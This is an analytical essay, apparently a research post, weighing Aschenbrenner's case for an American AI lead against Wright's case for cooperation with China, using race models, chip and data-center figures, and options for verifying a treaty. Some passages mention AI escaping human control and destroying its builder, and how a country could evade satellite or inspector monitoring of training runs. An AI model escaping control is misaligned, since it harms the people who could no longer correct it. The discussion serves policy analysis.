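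In the Berkeley war game, Labenz played the AI companies' safety teams. Their tests found little wrong apart from some odd behaviour that nobody could explain, and he demanded a speed limit on AI development. The player who ran OpenAI refused because of China. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind in a race. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

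Wright's point suggests a political problem with Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety. To win support for a crash programme, leaders would have to persuade Congress and the public that falling behind China would be intolerable, and later persuade them to give up six months of the lead.

Wright's main reason for changing course is that some dangers cross borders. Someone might use AI to engineer a pandemic far worse than Covid, or release a hacking program that copies itself from one data center to the next. American laws can't prevent this in other countries, so the United States needs to know what people are building there, and China needs to know the same about America. Wright thinks formal inspections would not be enough. He also wants "organic transparency", his term for the knowledge that comes from being fully engaged with a country and on good terms with it.

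Rivals have sometimes cooperated on safety without becoming friends. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. Wright accepts that rivals can make such deals even when relations are tense, but doubts that a few deals would be enough for AI.

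### What China wants

Many American hawks assume that China would use superintelligence to impose its form of government on other countries. Wright says that people in Washington rarely examine this assumption. He suspects they are projecting, because the United States has invaded and sanctioned countries to change how they are governed. In his view, China will do business with any regime and wants trade and votes in international bodies rather than countries that copy its system. He says that China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has on average done so illegally at least once per president.

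Wright's claim about China is too strong. Its last large war was indeed the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, but in 1984 its troops shelled and seized hills on the Vietnamese border, and in 1988 its forces killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands. In 2020, twenty Indian soldiers died in a hand-to-hand fight with Chinese troops on a disputed border. Wright himself calls China's treatment of the Philippines heavy-handed. None of this comes close to the American invasion of Iraq, so his contrast holds, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because China has never had a decisive advantage to abuse. A count of attacks on other countries also leaves out Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory.

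As Wright says, the permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner fears could arise even if China's leaders had no wish to export their system.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite a November 2024 forum post by the journalist Garrison Lovely, *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*.

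Patel put this worry to Aschenbrenner, who admitted that the trade-off was difficult and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. But China's leaders don't need to read the essays if American officials act on them, because they would see from a crash programme and speeches about winning how Washington now views AI. Some critics draw a parallel with genetic engineering, where people in the West also predicted that China would race ahead. Instead, after the scientist He Jiankui created gene-edited babies and Western ethicists protested, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China seems to have followed Western opinion in that case, and Western opinion on AI may now be encouraging it to race.

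Aschenbrenner expects American progress to alert China in any case, but the timing also matters. He says a long lead is much safer than a short one. If he is right, anything that makes China respond a year earlier greatly increases the danger.

Critics also point to Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. Its assets peaked at $45 billion before the fund collapsed, according to Son's CNBC report, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026). His financial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't refute his argument.

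### Whether restraint could hold

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor on leave to work at Amodei's company, Anthropic, interviewed Wright for Lawfare and gave what is probably the hawks' best reply. He said that even the most extreme hawks would like to cooperate with China, just as the early nuclear strategists would have been glad to see the superpowers become friends and throw away their bombs. The issue is whether institutions could sustain cooperation when each side fears that the other will take advantage.

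Wright answered that he wants "global governance", as decentralized as possible, and that people must get better at seeing things from other countries' point of view. This doesn't explain how anyone would catch a country that cheated. He proposed a more concrete deal to Labenz. For one presidential term, China would promise not to invade Taiwan or stage threatening displays near it. In return, the United States would stop sending weapons there, and the president would try to prevent visits like the one Nancy Pelosi made as Speaker of the House. The two governments would then have a better basis for talks on inspecting each other's data centers. Taiwan would have to accept weaker defenses in exchange for a promise, and Wright doesn't say what would happen if China broke it.

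Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come closer to answering Rozenshtein. They grant the assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing defeats its own purpose.

They see only three ways an American project could avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no rival to race against. The Americans might keep the project secret, but its data centers and electricity use would reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, in which case the race is close and the safety margin has disappeared. Good security would stop China from keeping pace by stealing the work, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

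They make a similar argument about control. A system could gain a decisive advantage over every army and every rival AI only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. If it then escaped, it would be powerful enough to destroy the country that built it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end American democracy, as Patel also feared.

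Aschenbrenner can answer part of this objection. He believed in 2024 that China had not yet understood the stakes but soon would. If he was right, the United States could have reason to build a lead before a rival appears. The point about a close race is harder for him to answer, because his offer depends on China seeing that it can no longer win.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table has those last two scores the wrong way round for the game they describe.)

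Suppose American officials think China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to them on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. With those scores, even inspections that are far from perfect could make restraint sensible.

The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning alone. If winning alone scores 9 instead of 2, officials need to be more than 50% confident that China will hold back before holding back is the better choice for them too. If it scores above 10, racing is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman set the score low because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or dictatorship. Aschenbrenner would set it much higher because he thinks the United States could probably win safely and would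 use its victory well.

Their paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. In it, American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider both outcomes equally bad, so they build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could achieve this as long as superintelligence requires enormous data centers, but they admit this would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

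## The questions that decide the dispute, and the evidence on them

Aschenbrenner wants a longer lead and Wright wants less hostility, and a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how these aims can conflict. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

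Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team does better by overtaking if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the trailing team a reason to undercut it.

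With a lead (*D*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 20%. Doubling both the lead and the enmity leaves it at 60%.

So the dispute depends partly on whether seeking a lead raises enmity, and by how much. In this calculation, enmity is how bad the trailing team, China, would find an American victory. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would lower enmity at the end of the race. Wright expects years of racing to raise it first, until China no longer believes the offer.

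Neither side uses this model, and it omits first strikes. The trailing team in the model can only hurry or lose, so a longer lead always helps, but in reality a longer lead might provoke an attack. A *D* of 0.2 means the trailing team must accept 20 percentage points less safety than the leader to draw level, and nobody knows how many months of lead that equals.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of catastrophe when skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum, and every team knows all the teams' skill levels. The risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the best two of five are usually closer in skill. If two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, the risk falls to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see some value in secrecy between hostile teams, as Aschenbrenner does, but they warn that it can hinder trust.

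### Would the United States spend a lead on safety?

The number of teams matters because the American labs still race each other. For now, Washington has chosen a much looser arrangement than the government project Aschenbrenner expected. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Aschenbrenner expected the government project by 2027 or 2028, so his forecast could still come true.

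Two months later Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief, Amodei (2026), says the main aims were to protect the model weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

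The effect on the pace of AI is far smaller. Anthropic has put off one training run while the rest of its research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

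Six weeks is the extra time Anthropic has to secure and align one model, while two to three days is the extra time everyone else has to prepare for what follows. The six-month pause Aschenbrenner imagines in the middle of an intelligence explosion would require a company to stop most of its AI research, and Anthropic's decision is weak evidence about whether any company would do that. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

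Still, the episode fits Aschenbrenner's reasoning fairly well. If Anthropic is a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, it can delay for six weeks and still be ahead. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, guesses that American labs feel freer to slow down because Chinese companies have begun to fall behind. That would slightly support seeking a lead, but it is one reader's guess about motives.

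Amodei also proposes a law that would cause a longer delay. It would bar developers, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that if this rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that wait were kept up throughout an intelligence explosion, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

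A law of this kind would do part of the job Aschenbrenner assigns to the government project. No lab would lose ground to an American competitor by obeying it, and the labs wouldn't have to merge. Some in the industry may support it, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. But the law would not bind China, and Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

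Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety work needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's "healthy" two-year lead would also be too short, and a lead could at best give time to negotiate. If a few more months of work would be enough, the lead is very valuable.

If a lab got worrying results and stopped using AI for its research for several months, even with a competitor close behind, that would be convincing evidence that labs will slow down for safety. No lab has done this. If the American lead over China grows and the labs still spend only days of it on safety, Aschenbrenner's best argument for having a lead will look much weaker.

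### Is China racing, and how close is it?

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Huawei's chips were good enough for electricity to become a tighter limit than chips, which would favour China. So far, chips have held China back more. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei will also make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 6 million, so its chips will provide roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing power in total. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, in large part because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

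Aschenbrenner compared the two companies' chips on value for money, which these numbers don't measure. His mistake was underestimating how hard it would be for China to make enough chips.

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

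China is building power plants on a vast scale, which could help it narrow the gap with the United States, according to Yew and Wen (2026) in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Dylan Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has more than two-fifths of the American capacity by power, though much of that is for ordinary computing. It has a far smaller share of the AI chips, so more power plants will help it only when it has more good chips to run.

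Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than all this suggests. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. In *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh thinks the lead has recently grown to nine months, from between three and six. Either figure falls between the neck-and-neck race that Aschenbrenner fears and the two-year lead he wants. The six-month pause he imagines would use up most of a nine-month lead.

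Parekh names three ways Chinese companies have kept up: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented chips at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and roughly equal to Huawei's whole output for the year. In November 2026 the US government and the American labs moved to close off all three routes.

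Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by stealing algorithms and weights. Distillation requires only access to a model that an American company already sells, but unlike a thief, the follower must wait until the leader releases something worth copying. If an American lab kept its best models to itself during an intelligence explosion, distillation would stop working, and the real lead might be longer than it appears in today's comparisons. China could still steal the weights, as Aschenbrenner warned.

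Aschenbrenner's forecast of an all-out Chinese mobilization has the least support so far. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can license, while it tries to build its own industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition within two years would probably buy every good chip it could get. China may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, a policy better suited to a long competition than a short one. Bessent also has an interest in saying that American policy is working.

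China's statements about AI have become more alarmed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The post *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

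The essay makes it harder to believe that Beijing regards superintelligence as science fiction, but it doesn't show what Beijing will do. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason both to prevent one and to get there first. China is also behind, and the side that is behind gains most if everyone slows down, so Beijing's calls for caution would make sense even if it privately wanted to win.

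China's treatment of its best models would be better evidence. Chinese developers still publish the weights of many of them, which would be odd if the state saw these models as future weapons. If they stopped, or if the state moved chips from competing companies to a single project, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look much stronger.

### Could an agreement hold?

The two governments have started with promises that are easy to keep. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks in September 2026 as their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. At the September summit, the two sides set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence") and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi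 agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

None of this limits the AI that either country may build. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs must keep their lead. The incident channel could still help in a crisis. If a Chinese data center failed for no obvious reason, Chinese officials could ask Washington about it before deciding it was sabotage, though they might not believe the answer.

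So China is willing to talk, as Mowshowitz hoped, but nobody has yet tested Aschenbrenner's breakout argument. Testing it would require an actual limit on development and a reliable way to detect cheating.

The work on Horinger is a small trial of Dwarkesh Patel's idea of watching data centers from above. Cottier and Bye bought commercial satellite images and counted the cooling units on each roof to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They ruled out one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for AI chips. They concluded that other buildings were running because they saw water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades. Outsiders could therefore find a large AI site and tell roughly when it began operating, without inspectors or help from Huawei.

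They could not count the chips, so they inferred the number from Huawei's sales. Their 90% range for the site's computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, a factor of almost four. The uncertainty has been greater for China as a whole, since Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of its data center capacity differed by a factor of 15.

Whether satellites could catch a country cheating also depends on how it cheats. Building new data centers would give plenty of warning, since Everlyn and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts takes 12 months to build in China. Secretly switching existing chips to a forbidden training run might give none. Satellites are far too weak a check if three months of cheating could give a country a decisive advantage, but they might be a good start if it would take two years.

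In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually use these methods without revealing their secrets, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in November 2025. It would cap the computing power used for training, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research. They believe it would have been technically sufficient at the time but admit that the political will was lacking. Better algorithms would weaken the treaty, because developers could then do more with less computing power.

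American policy may also be making inspection harder. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad sit in buildings whose foreign owners could, in principle, help inspectors. The November restrictions push those companies toward Huawei's chips inside China, which probably lengthens the American lead but also makes Chinese AI harder to check.

Some people in the industry want to make a slowdown possible before anyone decides whether to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

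Lifland would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American labs would resume work, as slowly as they could without losing. In the model's terms, he would give up some of *D* in the hope of lowering *e*. Three months of fruitless talks would use up a third of a nine-month lead, or half of a six-month one.

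The United States and China could learn something about verification while giving up much less. Each could open one large data center to the other's inspectors, then secretly start a forbidden training run there to see if they noticed. If the inspectors missed it, Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty would be much harder to dismiss. If they caught it within days, the remaining problem would be finding hidden sites, which is closer to what arms inspectors already know how to do.
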